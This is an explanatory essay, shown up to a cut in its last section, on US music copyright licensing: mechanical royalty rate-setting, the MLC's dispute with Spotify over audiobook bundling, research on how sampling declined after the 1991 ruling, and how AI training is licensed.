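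The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the arrangement was fair because songwriters can avoid losing their money by identifying themselves and their songs to the MLC, a requirement it called "an exceedingly low bar". But many people seem not to know they need to do this. In 2025 the MLC tracked down more than 220 owners who had never registered and paid them nearly $4 million. The average payment was about $18,000, so the owners probably had not decided that the money was too little to claim.

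### Who pays for the system

The MLC employs more than 180 people and spent about $44 million in 2025. Streaming and download services cover its costs of collecting and distributing royalties through a separate charge, and the MLC deducts nothing from what it pays owners. The charge came to $40.2 million in 2025, or 4.26% of the royalties the services reported.

The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the services to pay the charge because it thought they gained most from no longer having to negotiate thousands of licences. The Copyright Royalty Board, the panel of judges that sets the royalties, decides the charge in a separate proceeding, where it may not consider the royalty rates. Services with large direct deals must also contribute, so that they can't use those deals to avoid the charge. Songwriters and publishers still bear the cost of registering their songs and correcting errors.

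### Why samples stayed outside

Section 115 leaves many uses to negotiation. It does not cover putting a song in a film soundtrack or supplying background music to shops. It also excludes samples, because they copy someone else's recording and put a piece of one song into another.

The ban on copied recordings predates affordable sampling keyboards and was aimed at businesses that duplicated hit records without the label's consent. In the early 1970s, these businesses argued that the compulsory licence for the songs made the copying lawful. Four federal appeals courts rejected the argument, and Congress wrote their position into the 1976 Act. The House committee added that it did not intend to make labels license "unauthorized duplicators or others".

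Legal scholars have proposed a compulsory licence for samples since the early 1990s, usually with section 115 as the model. A musician could sample a work without the owners' consent by notifying them and paying a set royalty. None of these proposals has become law. The US Department of Commerce considered a similar licence for remixes and rejected it in January 2016, finding no proven need to change the law. Steven Tyler of Aerosmith was among the musicians who had opposed the idea because they wanted to keep the right to refuse.

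Such a licence raises practical objections. A standard fee per song makes some sense for covers, which use a whole composition, but it fits samples less well because a sample can be anything from a single horn chord to the main riff of the new track. The law would also have to limit how much a musician may take. Otherwise, someone could add a drumbeat to an entire hit record and sell the result after paying only the statutory fee. And if each sample had its own fee, the total could still exceed what a record earns, as negotiated royalties would have done for *Paul's Boutique*.

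Lawmakers could solve the last problem by setting one total for all the samples in a song. If they reserved 30% of the new song's income for the owners of everything sampled in it, the owners of a single sample would share the full 30%. With three samples, each would earn its owners 10%, and no late demand could raise the total. The blanket licence for streaming similarly divides one sum among many songs. The split would be crude, since a snare drum might earn as much as a famous riff, but section 115 also pays the same royalty for a hit and a forgotten album track of the same length.

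Politics probably explains the failure better than these difficulties do. In 1909 songwriters gained a new royalty, and in 2018 streaming services wanted protection from lawsuits while publishers wanted to be paid. Record labels, by contrast, can already refuse permission for samples and charge whatever a musician will pay. A compulsory licence might bring them fees for samples that nobody clears today, but they would lose control over the valuable ones. Even as it created the blanket licence for streaming, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that it supported "a true free market" for copyrighted works and described compulsory licences as limited exceptions. A better royalty formula would not have satisfied Tyler either, because he objected to losing the right to refuse.

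## How the statutory rate is set

### From two cents to a royalty board

Congress fixed the mechanical royalty at 2 cents a copy in 1909 and didn't change it until the 1976 Copyright Act took effect in January 1978. The US consumer price index, which starts in 1913, rose from an average of 9.9 that year to 60.6 in 1977, so a songwriter needed about 12 cents to buy what 2 cents had bought in 1913.

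The two-cent royalty was probably low even in 1909. *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (Victor, 2019) describes earlier bills that would have set the royalty at 10% of a record's retail price or 5% of the manufacturer's revenue, or copied it from existing private deals. Congress chose a flat sum and gave no clear reason. In 1958 the music publisher Ralph Peer compared the fixed royalty to capping the price of butter at 15 cents a pound in 1909 and never raising it.

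In the 1976 Act, Congress raised the royalty to 2.75 cents and left later changes to a new Copyright Royalty Tribunal of five commissioners appointed by the President. In 1980 the tribunal heard from publishers, songwriters and record labels for 46 days. The publishers and songwriters argued that the royalty was unfairly low given inflation and rising label profits. The tribunal raised it to 4 cents. This was less than they wanted, partly because the tribunal thought labels had done far more than songwriters to open new markets for music. For the next two decades the two sides mostly settled. Congress replaced the tribunal with temporary arbitration panels in 1993, and the panels with the Copyright Royalty Board in 2004.

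| Year the rate began | Royalty per song | What 2 cents in 1913 would equal at that year's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 2.75 cents | 13 cents |
| 1981 | 4 cents | 18 cents |
| 2006 | 9.1 cents | 41 cents |
| 2023 | 12 cents | 62 cents |
| 2027 | 13.6 cents | 68 cents (October 2026 prices) |

These rates apply to vinyl, CDs and downloads. The judges now adjust them every year for inflation, and Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) gives the 2027 rate as 13.6 cents or 2.62 cents a minute, whichever is larger. But the adjustments start from the 2023 rate of 12 cents, so they don't make up for earlier inflation. The royalty would have to be about 15 cents to match the buying power of 9.1 cents in 2006. A price of 68 cents still wouldn't be sensible, since a label would owe more than $8 for a twelve-song album.

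### How a proceeding works

The judges set new rates every five years. They call the proceedings Phonorecords I, II and so on, after the statute's word for discs, tapes and other objects that hold recorded sound. The Copyright Royalty Board (2025) opened Phonorecords V, which covers 2028 to 2032, in late December 2025. Anyone with a significant interest had until January 30, 2026, to file a petition to join and pay $150.

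The National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) and the Nashville Songwriters Association International usually represent the owners. They face record companies, which pay the royalty on discs and downloads, and the largest streaming services. Individuals can also take part. The songwriter George Johnson represented himself in Phonorecords III and proposed that every streaming service add a "Buy Button", with at least 80% of the proceeds going to the owners of the song and the recording.

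The parties first have about three months to negotiate. If they agree, the judges publish the settlement for comment. Once the judges adopt it, it applies even to songwriters who had no part in it. The judges can also reject a settlement, as they did in 2022 when publishers and labels proposed keeping the 9.1-cent royalty for five more years. The two sides then proposed 12 cents. The three largest labels and the three largest publishers belong to the same three companies, so they may have less reason to bargain hard than ordinary buyers and sellers.

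If the parties can't settle, each side proposes rates and submits written testimony. In discovery, each can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The judges can therefore study private contracts and internal accounts. They then hold a hearing, which lasted five weeks in Phonorecords III.

Much of the testimony comes from economists, who look for benchmarks, or prices that people have agreed on for something similar. For songs on a streaming service, one economist might start from what services pay labels for recordings, and another from the previous settlement on songs. Each then adjusts the figure for differences between the benchmark market and the one at issue, and their results can differ widely.

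Economists also use a method from game theory called the Shapley value. It gives each participant the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Suppose a song, a recording and a streaming service together earn $90, and earn nothing if any of them is missing. The owner of each gets $30. If a second service could replace the first, neither service is essential, so each gets only $7.50, while the owners of the song and the recording get $37.50 each. An economist who treats all streaming companies as a single service will therefore recommend lower royalties than one who treats them as competitors.

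At least two of the three judges must agree on a decision. They can rehear a case only in exceptional circumstances, according to the D.C. Circuit's *George Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board and Librarian of Congress* (2020). The Register of Copyrights may check the decision for legal errors before the Librarian of Congress publishes it. A party that objects can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

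### Policy goals or market prices

In proceedings that began before October 2018, the judges had to pursue four aims when they set a mechanical rate: to make as many creative works as possible available to the public; to give owners a fair return and users a fair income; to reflect what each side contributed in creativity, technology, investment and risk; and to limit disruption to the industries involved.

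In practice, Victor writes, rate-setters looked for a range of comparable market prices, then chose a point within it that served these aims, often near the bottom. In 1998 an arbitration panel set a low royalty for digital music services that played recordings over cable and satellite, partly because the services had developed technology that brought music to a larger audience. The panel said a rate set this way need not match a market price "and rarely does".

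Congress dropped the four aims in the Music Modernization Act, the 2018 law that created the blanket licence. The judges must now choose the rates that "a willing buyer and a willing seller" would have negotiated. They can't observe such a deal, because any service that dislikes a publisher's price can fall back on the compulsory licence. They have to infer the rates from other markets, where sellers may have unusual power.

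The judges dealt with this problem in a decision on internet radio, published in 2016 under the same standard. The record companies pointed to the prices they charged on-demand services such as Spotify. But these services need the recordings of every major label. If one label asks too much, a service can't replace its catalogue with another label's, because subscribers expect both. The labels therefore have little reason to undercut one another. Economists call this a complementary oligopoly. It resembles the holdout problem in the ten-owner example, except that each owner controls a huge catalogue.

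The judges decided that their benchmark should come from an "effectively competitive" market, where sellers have to worry about losing business to each other. They adjusted the on-demand prices downward to remove the effect of the labels' market power. Record companies objected that the law required actual market prices, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the adjustment in 2018, finding the words "willing buyer and willing seller" ambiguous enough to allow it.

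The parties can also rig benchmarks. In the first internet radio case under the willing-buyer standard, an arbitration panel found that labels had made deals at inflated prices to cite as evidence. The panel relied on the one benchmark it considered untainted, but the resulting royalties were still too high for many stations. Congress suspended the royalties and let the parties negotiate new ones.

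Victor thinks the move to market prices was a mistake. In his view, the mechanical licence did more than save transaction costs, because its low rates helped new technologies such as the player piano reach the public while still paying songwriters something. He also doubts that the Aeolian Company's attempt to buy up exclusive rights explains the 1909 law, since fewer than half of active music publishers had signed with it. He argues that market-based royalties protect songwriters' incomes but don't account for the listeners who gain from cheap new services. Victor represented a participant in Phonorecords III, though he says he relied only on public information.

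The main reply is that a songwriter who can't refuse a licence should at least receive what a buyer would have paid, because otherwise the songwriter is subsidising someone else's business. The Copyright Office concluded in a 2015 report, quoted by the economist Gans (2019), that regulation had held song royalties below what labels could negotiate for the same uses. It saw no principled reason to let labels set their own streaming prices but deny songwriters the same freedom.

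Low song royalties may not help listeners much either. The law professor Lichtman compares songs and recordings to right and left shoes. If the government cuts the price of right shoes, people will pay more for left ones, so their sellers can raise the price. A streaming service that saves money on songs may end up paying more to labels. This weakens Victor's argument more for today's services than for the early record business, because federal law gave recordings no copyright then. His answer is to extend compulsory licensing to the recordings that on-demand services use, but labels would probably fight that as hard as a compulsory licence for samples.

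Victor also concedes that a rate based on policy might be no lower than one based on the market. He doesn't propose a figure, because that would take an economic analysis he did not attempt. He thinks the judges may still be able to consider public access, since the 2018 law requires them to weigh the "relative roles" of owners and services.

### One month of streaming royalties

Streaming services pay a share of their revenue instead of a fixed sum per song, with several safeguards. The D.C. Circuit described the calculation under the 2014 rules, and the basic steps are the same today. The current percentages come from Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026).

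Suppose a service has 1 million subscribers who each paid $10 in one month of 2026. It first applies the headline rate, 15.3% of revenue, which comes to $1.53 million. It then works out an alternative, which is 26.2% of its payments to record labels or $1.10 per subscriber, whichever is lower. The total for the songs is the higher of the headline figure and the alternative.

That total covers both performance and mechanical royalties. The service subtracts what it has already paid for the right to perform the songs publicly, and the remainder is the mechanical royalty. If the remainder is less than 60 cents per subscriber, the service must pay 60 cents per subscriber instead. The second column of the table shows the calculation if a promotion cuts the same service's revenue to $6 million and its contracts with labels keep its payments for recordings from falling as fast.

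| | Normal month | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $10,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| 15.3% of revenue | $1,530,000 | $918,000 |
| Payments to labels | $5,500,000 | $4,000,000 |
| 26.2% of payments to labels | $1,441,000 | $1,048,000 |
| Cap of $1.10 per subscriber | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Total for songs | $1,530,000 | $1,048,000 |
| Performance royalties already paid | $730,000 | $500,000 |
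| Remainder | $800,000 | $548,000 |
| Minimum of 60 cents per subscriber | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Mechanical royalty due | $800,000 | $600,000 |

If subscribers played 400 million songs in the normal month, each play earned 0.2 cents in mechanical royalties, and the owners of a song with a million plays shared $2,000. (Songs over five minutes count as slightly more than one play.) During the promotion, the same number of plays would earn $1,500. Revenue fell by 40%, but the mechanical royalty fell by only 25% because the link to label payments and the 60-cent minimum limited the loss.

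There is no fixed price per play. If subscribers listen twice as much and pay the same, each play earns half as much.

### Five years of rates, settled in the sixth

Phonorecords III was supposed to set these rates for 2018 to 2022. The judges began the proceeding in January 2016. The parties settled the royalties for discs and downloads but not for streaming. Publishers wanted services to pay a fee per play or per subscriber, whichever was greater. The services wanted to keep the existing formula but lower or remove its minimum payments.

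On January 27, 2018, after the new period had begun, two of the three judges voted to raise the headline rate from 10.5% to 15.1% in yearly steps. They also removed the cap on the alternative based on label payments. They wanted songwriters' pay to keep up with the labels' if a service offered cheap student and family plans to attract subscribers and put off making money from them.

Without the cap, however, song royalties would rise whenever the labels used their market power to charge more. The two judges recognised this danger but predicted that labels would accept less money to keep the streaming services in business. Amazon, Google, Pandora and Spotify appealed, as did the publishers, who thought the rates were still too low.

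In August 2020 the D.C. Circuit sent part of the decision back. It held that the judges had not given the parties fair warning of the new structure and had not properly explained why they rejected an earlier settlement as a benchmark. It also found that, after issuing their initial decision, the judges had rewritten the definition of revenue from bundles (music that a service sells together with something else) without identifying any legal authority for doing so.

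The parties filed new evidence and argued the case again in March 2022. The judges ruled that July, and the two sides then disputed the wording of the regulations for months. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) appeared on August 10, 2023, more than seven months after the period had ended. It kept the increase to 15.1% and otherwise returned to the older formula, including the caps.

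| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final headline rate | 11.4% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 15.1% |

Someone who wrote a song streamed in January 2018 waited more than five and a half years to learn the final rate. Owners received the older, lower rate while the case was back before the judges, according to NMPA's *Phonorecords III Remand Upholds 15.1% Rate Increase, Reduces Some Protections* (2022). At the headline rate, a service with $10 million in monthly revenue in 2022 would have owed $1.05 million under the old percentage and $1.51 million under the final one, with the $460,000 difference due later. The MLC's *August Member Newsletter* (2023) told songwriters and publishers only that they were "one step closer" to their final adjusted payments.

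### The current rates and the next ones

By then the parties had already agreed on rates for 2023 to 2027, the period covered by Phonorecords IV. In 2021 Spotify and Pandora had proposed going back to a headline rate of 10.5%, while publishers and songwriters had asked for 20%. About ten months later the two sides settled on 15.1% for 2023, rising to 15.35% in 2027. The judges accepted the deal in December 2022, before the period began.

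Phonorecords IV was the first mechanical case under the willing-buyer standard, but because of the settlement, the judges never had to apply it to streaming. They may have to do so in Phonorecords V. Music Business Worldwide reported that in October 2026, Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora asked to keep the 2027 rates until 2032. Amazon wants to cut the headline rate to 13.4%.

Publishers and songwriters have proposed four calculations, and each service would owe whichever came out highest: $2.40 per subscriber, 0.4 cents per play, a fifth of its revenue, or 40% of its payments to labels. For the service in the earlier example, the per-subscriber charge would be the largest, at $2.4 million a month, compared with $1.53 million under the current formula.

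David Israelite, the head of the NMPA, defends the 40% figure by arguing that labels negotiate in a free market. The judges rejected that description in the internet radio decision. If they again find that the labels' prices reflect a lack of competition, they may adjust those prices before using them as a benchmark for songs.

The royalties for discs and downloads are less contested. In July 2026 the judges invited comments on a settlement that would continue the current rates, with yearly inflation adjustments, until 2032. Casini and Coleman (2026) responded in *Comments of Kevin M. Casini and Kaila C. Coleman, J.D. Regarding Phonorecords* by recalling Casini's earlier complaint that the rate had not kept pace with inflation or with the value that others get from songs.

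### Adding audiobooks to lower the bill

A royalty based on revenue also depends on how much of the revenue counts as music revenue. In March 2024 Spotify began reporting its US Premium subscription as a bundle because it now included 15 hours of audiobook listening a month. Services split a bundle's revenue according to what its parts cost separately, and calculate the headline royalty only on the music part.

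Suppose the service in the earlier example sells a music plan and an audiobook plan for $10 a month each, then offers both together for $10. Its million subscribers pay the same as before, but only half of the $10 million now counts as music revenue, so 15.3% of music revenue falls from $1.53 million to $765,000.

The alternative calculation prevents the royalty from falling by more than half. For a bundle, it is 24.5% of payments to labels, or $1,347,500 if those payments don't change. After subtracting $730,000 in performance royalties, the service owes $617,500, which is 23% less than the $800,000 it owed before. Without the alternative, it would have owed only the minimum for bundles, 33 cents per subscriber, or $330,000. An AI developer could reduce a revenue-based royalty in a similar way by selling its model as part of a larger software package.

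The MLC, which collects these royalties, sued Spotify in May 2024, arguing that Premium was not really a bundle. Judge Analisa Torres of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the case in January 2025, finding that the audiobooks had "more than token value". She refused to reconsider in March but withdrew the final judgment, and in September 2025 she let The MLC file a new complaint.

The new complaint, filed that October, challenges Spotify's valuation of the audiobooks at $9.99, the price of an audiobook plan it sells separately. The MLC says this valuation cuts the music share of Premium revenue from 100% to as little as 37% (Boles, 2026, *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*). Spotify answered that competitors such as Audible and Barnes & Noble charge as much or more for similar plans. It added that using the $7.95 price of the cheapest rival plan The MLC had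 named would raise the royalties only slightly.

The two sides measure the money at stake differently. Spotify told regulators that if it lost completely, it would owe about €256 million in extra royalties for March 2024 to June 2025, before penalties and interest. In June 2026 the NMPA put the total loss to songwriters and publishers since 2024 at about $480 million, an estimate Spotify has not accepted. Meanwhile, several large publishers, including those of Universal and Sony, have signed direct deals with Spotify. The NMPA says most of what Spotify pays under these deals is for additional rights, such as rights to use lyrics and videos.

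On September 1, 2026, Torres refused to let The MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case is over, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026). She also rejected Spotify's defence that The MLC had unfairly singled it out. For now, Spotify may treat Premium as a bundle, but the court has yet to decide whether Spotify values the audiobooks correctly.

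## What the two regimes did to music and the music business

Musicians who sample pay whatever the owners ask, while those who record covers never have to pay more than the statutory rate. Researchers can count samples fairly well because volunteers list them on a website called WhoSampled. There is less evidence on the effects of the mechanical licence, and it comes mostly from contracts and industry practice.

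### Fewer samples in each song

*How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (Sewell, 2014) classified every sample in the music of five groups, including Public Enemy, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys. *All Samples Cleared!* (McLeish, 2020) applied most of that classification to 307 hip-hop songs from the Billboard charts of 1988 to 1993, about 50 for each year. These included hits by pop acts such as MC Hammer, whom historians of sampling tend to ignore.

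| | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per song (McLeish) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Samples per song (Sewell's five groups) | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Replayed passages per song (McLeish) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Songs with no samples (McLeish) | 15% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 14% | 6% |

McLeish's average fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 1993. Most of the fall came after the ruling against Biz Markie's record company in December 1991. But the 1992 average only matched the 1988 one, so 1990 was a peak rather than the normal level.

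The heaviest samplers changed most. Nine of the songs from 1990 had ten or more samples, while no song from 1993 had more than seven. Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988) had at least 23, but most hits of the time used only a few, and sampling on that scale continued much as before. The share of songs with no samples was lower in 1993 than in 1988.

Producers also gave up some kinds of sample more readily than others. Brief sounds laid over the beat, such as a shout or a blast of horns, fell from 26% of all samples in 1990 to 7% in 1993. Loops that formed a song's foundation rose from 44% to 59%. McLeish thinks producers who had to pay for each sample wanted "more bang for their buck", so they chose long passages that listeners would recognise. Dr. Dre's "Let Me Ride", for example, loops the whole band from Parliament's "Mothership Connection" and has singers re-record its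 chorus.

Replaying old music, which doesn't require the label's permission, also became more common. About 60% of the 1993 songs contained a replayed passage, up from 38% the year before. Producers did this partly to save money and partly because hiring musicians let them control each instrument separately. Replays surged again around 2021, which MIDiA Research's *Looking forward and back* attributes largely to a boom in sales of song catalogues, whose owners want new income from old songs.

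### How much of this the lawsuits caused

In Sewell's figures, samples per song fell from 4.0 to 2.7 in 1991. The judge's ruling can't explain that drop because it came only two weeks before the end of the year, but earlier disputes might, since De La Soul and others had already settled claims out of court. Sewell attributes the later changes largely to fear of lawsuits but does not regard them as simply a loss, because each group found new ways to make music with fewer samples.

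*All Samples Cleared!* (Brandão Saúde, 2020), a master's thesis with the same title as McLeish's, found no clear effect. It examined 16 Billboard charts of 50 hip-hop, rap and R&B songs each, half from before the ruling and half from after. The average number of samples per chart rose from 48 to 63 and the replayed share rose from 19% to 26%, but neither change showed a statistically significant break at the ruling.

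Some of the rise in samples could come from better documentation, because WhoSampled and other sites had no information on about 16 songs per chart in the earlier period and 11 in the later one. Without those songs, the average still rises from about 1.4 samples per song to 1.6. The conflict with McLeish more likely arises because these charts included R&B, whose singers were then taking up hip-hop beats. More songs could contain a sample or two even as the songs with 15 or 20 disappeared. Eight charts on each side of the ruling are also too few to detect anything but a large change.

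Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, supports McLeish's account with a larger statistical study. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 ruling, almost entirely because musicians put fewer samples in each song, though they were about as likely as before to use at least one. They also sampled a narrower range of music.

Taste and technology were changing at the same time. Dr. Dre's album *The Chronic*, released a year after the ruling, made a smoother sound fashionable, and Public Enemy's dense collages soon seemed dated. Early samplers held only a few seconds of sound. Machines with more memory made it easier to loop a long passage instead of combining many short ones. *Music Sampling in the Digital Age* (Cuntz and Samson, 2025) credits digital tools and new genres for changes in what musicians sampled. In the 1970s, about 60% of samples came from the sampler's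 own genre, but by the 1990s more than 60% came from other genres. For *Copyright Management and its Effect on the Sampling Practice*, Morey (2012) interviewed British dance producers and found that copyright was only one of several influences on them.

The cost of clearance probably reduced dense sampling, since the decline followed the ruling and producers first gave up the samples that added least for the money. But these counts don't show how much dense sampling would have declined through changes in fashion alone.

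Later figures are even harder to interpret. Tracklib's *State of Sampling* (2019) found samples in 20% of the top 100 songs of 2018, up from 14% a decade earlier. Tracklib sells licensed samples, so it has an interest in showing that sampling is popular. In hip-hop, the *State of Sampling Report 2019* (2019) found samples in 32% of the biggest songs of 2019, compared with 94% of McLeish's songs from 1993. The two hip-hop lists use different methods, and much besides the law changed in those 26 years.

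### Who could still sample

Many musicians and lawyers believe that sample clearance favours stars, who have the money and contacts to get it. McLeish describes the expensive samples in Jay-Z and Kanye West's music as a kind of conspicuous consumption. Their 2011 song "Otis" is built on Otis Redding's "Try a Little Tenderness" and credits Redding as a featured artist.

Watson found that sampling fell most among the most prominent artists. A hit attracts lawsuits, and major labels will not release a record until every sample is cleared, whereas an obscure musician could often sample without anyone noticing. So stars may have used fewer samples than before, even if they were still the only people who could afford the famous ones.

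Some musicians sampled without licenses. Gregg Gillis, who performs as Girl Talk, made his album *All Day* (2010) from more than 350 uncleared samples and gave it away online, relying on fair use. Such releases are hard to count, and the musicians who make them usually give up the money and promotion that a major label provides.

Other companies found that they could earn more from old music by suing over samples than by selling it. Critics call them "sample trolls" and often cite Bridgeport and its sister companies. TufAmerica, which acquired rights in older funk and soul, sued the Beastie Boys in 2012 over samples from the 1980s and lost because it had never obtained exclusive rights in the music. These cases show that the business existed, but not how many samples musicians avoided because of it. Sewell objects to histories that treat producers as innocent victims of trolls and greedy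 labels.

### What being sampled does to the original

Most studies find that a sample draws listeners to the old record. The record's owner would have a good reason to refuse if sampling drew them away.

Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2018), in *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, used ten years of sales data and 450 songs from the Billboard charts that contained samples. Sales of the sampled songs rose after the new songs entered the chart and peaked eight weeks later. The gain was larger if the sample included words or ran throughout the new song. On average, the owner of a sampled song could expect an extra $1,263.60 in sales over 20 weeks.

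They concluded that labels should consider letting musicians sample for free, as a form of advertising. By their own figure, a label would lose more than it gained by waiving even a $2,000 advance, the bottom of the usual range, for a musician who would have paid it. Free samples make more sense when the musician can't afford a licence, but then the new song is less likely to become a hit and advertise the old one.

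*What is the Value of Re-use?* (Watson, 2017) followed daily Spotify streams for 11,682 artists in 2015 and 2016. It compared artists whose work had been newly sampled or covered against similar artists whose work had not. Reuse raised an artist's streams by 3% on average. Little-known artists gained 6%, very prominent ones gained nothing, and artists whose music had rarely been reused before gained 15%. Because the study combined samples and covers, its figures can't be used to determine which helps the original more.

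In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Fair Use*, Asay, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect, with being sampled raising a song's streams by 48.4%. They also compared changes over time between affected and unaffected music, but they measured streams of the sampled song rather than of everything by the artist. Suppose an artist has 1 million streams a month, including 62,000 for the sampled song. A 48.4% rise adds about 30,000 streams, which is 3% of the artist's total, so the two results may be compatible.

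The average also hides many songs that gain little or nothing. In *Assessing the Impact of Sampling, Remixes, and Covers on Original Song Popularity*, dos Santos and Figueiredo (2024) compared Google searches for the original song in the 12 months before and after each of 884 samples, covers and remixes. Only 82 showed a statistically significant jump or drop at the release date, and chance alone would produce about 44 at the threshold they used. They also report a lasting influence in 64% of cases, but only among the 182 where they had found some effect, which is 13% of all 884.

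In experiments reported in *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect* (Bedi and Schuster, 2023), people thought less of a song if they believed that a new song sampling it had been poorly received. The effect was on opinion rather than sales, but it gives owners a reason to ask to hear the new song before they agree to the sample.

Songs gain from other kinds of reuse too. *Let that Sync in* (Aguiar and Chen, 2024) studied songs in films using data from Netflix and Shazam, an app that identifies music. People were substantially more likely to look up a song when more viewers saw the film, and the exposure also helped songs on Spotify's charts.

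Nearly all this evidence comes from uses that went ahead. Owners had probably refused some of the samples they expected to do damage, so the results can't show what would happen if they lost the right to refuse. The benefit also depends on people noticing the old song and looking for it. Someone listening to the output of a model trained on a million songs usually has no particular song to look for.

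### What songwriters earn from covers

Musicians make many covers; one database used in earlier research contains 855,000. On the charts that Brandão Saúde studied, about 3 songs in 50 were covers throughout the four years, while sampling varied widely from chart to chart.

It is harder to show that the compulsory licence caused this. Congress introduced it in 1909, when the record business was young, so there is no long earlier period to compare. Britain abolished its statutory licence for records in 1988, and musicians there still make covers, usually under a collecting society's standard terms. A cover uses only one composition, whose owner normally wants the royalty, so most covers would probably go ahead by agreement without a compulsory licence.

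The licence has a clearer effect on price. It caps what a songwriter can charge for a recording, but it does not stop a star from pressing the songwriter to accept less. In the 1970s Elvis Presley wanted to record Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You". His manager asked for half of the publishing rights, which many songwriters would have given up for the chance of an Elvis hit, but Parton refused. Presley could have recorded the song without her consent at the statutory rate of 2 cents a copy, but his manager wanted better terms than that.

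Record labels made such discounts routine for singers who write their own songs. Their contracts contain "controlled composition" clauses, which cover any song the singer wrote or controls. Under these clauses, labels typically pay 75% of the statutory rate and limit the number of songs per album that earn a royalty, according to the Copyright Office's 2015 report on music licensing.

Suppose a singer releases a CD of 12 songs when the statutory rate is 12 cents. At the full rate, the label would owe $1.44 in song royalties for each copy. A contract that pays 75% of the rate on no more than ten songs reduces this to 90 cents. If two of the songs are covers whose owners insist on the full 12 cents each, the label usually takes those 24 cents out of the 90. That leaves the singer 66 cents for ten original songs, or 6.6 cents each, little more than half the statutory rate.

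Congress restricted these clauses in 1995, but only for digital music. Labels now generally can't use them to reduce royalties on downloads and streams, except under older contracts and some that singers sign after finishing a recording. Without a similar restriction, publishers could use their contracts with authors to take back much of a statutory royalty for AI training.

### Easier access for streaming services, less control for songwriters

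The compulsory licence gives streaming services legal access to almost every published song without asking each owner, which samplers have never had. That access took years to achieve. *The Past is Prologue* (Peters, 2025) dates the dispute over on-demand streaming from 2001 to 2008, when publishers demanded a larger share of the revenue from labels and streaming services. The parties ended the dispute with an agreement that later became law. The blanket licence followed only in 2021.

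The compulsory licence for songs does not cover recordings, so a new on-demand streaming service must still bargain for those with a few powerful labels, which can refuse. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 but did not reach the United States until July 2011, after long negotiations with the major labels.

Many songwriters resent being unable to refuse the use of their songs. Prince complained in a 2011 television interview that other artists could record his songs without permission, and remarked that there was only one version of *Law & Order* but several of "Kiss". Like Steven Tyler, he objected to the use itself, regardless of how much it paid.

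Neil Young's protest against Spotify in 2022 showed how differently the law treats copyright in recordings and copyright in songs. He objected to a podcast that he thought spread false information about vaccines, and his label agreed to remove his recordings. Other people's covers of his songs remained. As a songwriter, Young couldn't have used the mechanical right to remove them, because Spotify could rely on the compulsory licence. Spotify also needs the right to perform songs publicly, but court decrees require ASCAP and BMI, the two largest societies that license this right, to grant it to any service that applies.

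Songwriters can't hold out for a better royalty, because services keep using their songs while the judges set the rate. Publishers have more leverage over rights that the licence does not cover, such as those for lyrics and videos.

### How much the licensing rule explains

Covers and samples would differ even if the same law governed both, so it is more useful to compare similar uses under different rules, or similar works with different numbers of owners.

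In *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, Didwania (2018) tracked how often later musicians reused early twentieth-century works before and after each work's copyright expired. Copyright reduced reuse by more than half. Reuse changed when the copyright expired, and tests with false expiry dates suggested that a gradual shift in taste was not the cause. But expiry removes the fee as well as the need for permission, so the study can't show how much reuse would have recovered if musicians had still had to pay a set price.

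There is better evidence that needing several people's consent reduces use, though it comes from films. *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing* reports that the average number of songwriters and publishers per song tripled between 1958 and 2021. Songs with more divided ownership were less likely to appear in films, where producers must negotiate for music. To separate the effect of divided ownership from differences between the songs, the study used the 2012 purchase of EMI Music Publishing by a group led by Sony, which brought some songs under fewer owners. A streaming service with a blanket licence can use a song with ten owners as easily as a song with one, although paying all ten may take longer.

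Both regimes apply to recordings played online. Under the 1995 law that Peters describes, internet radio stations whose listeners can't choose each song may use recordings under a compulsory licence, while on-demand services need the labels' consent. The compulsory licence let small stations start without negotiating with every label, but many found the official rates too high to stay in business.

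In sampling, the need for consent explains the refusals, the months of waiting, and the last-minute demands that a musician faces once the song is finished. It does not fully explain why albums like Public Enemy's disappeared, because a separate fee for every sample would have made them expensive whether or not consent was required.

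## How AI training is licensed now: lawsuits, settlements and private deals

Much like sampling producers in the 1980s, AI developers copied first and started to pay when owners sued or seemed likely to. American courts still haven't settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, as Williams found in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Because neither side can be sure of winning, some of the largest developers and owners have made deals instead of waiting for the courts to decide.

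### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on lawsuits by authors whose books had been used to train language models. Both ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed about how a model can harm the people whose work it was trained on.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He called training "transformative—spectacularly so" and thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given anyone copies of their work. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported, he also accepted the scanning of purchased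 books as fair use, but not the library of pirated ones.

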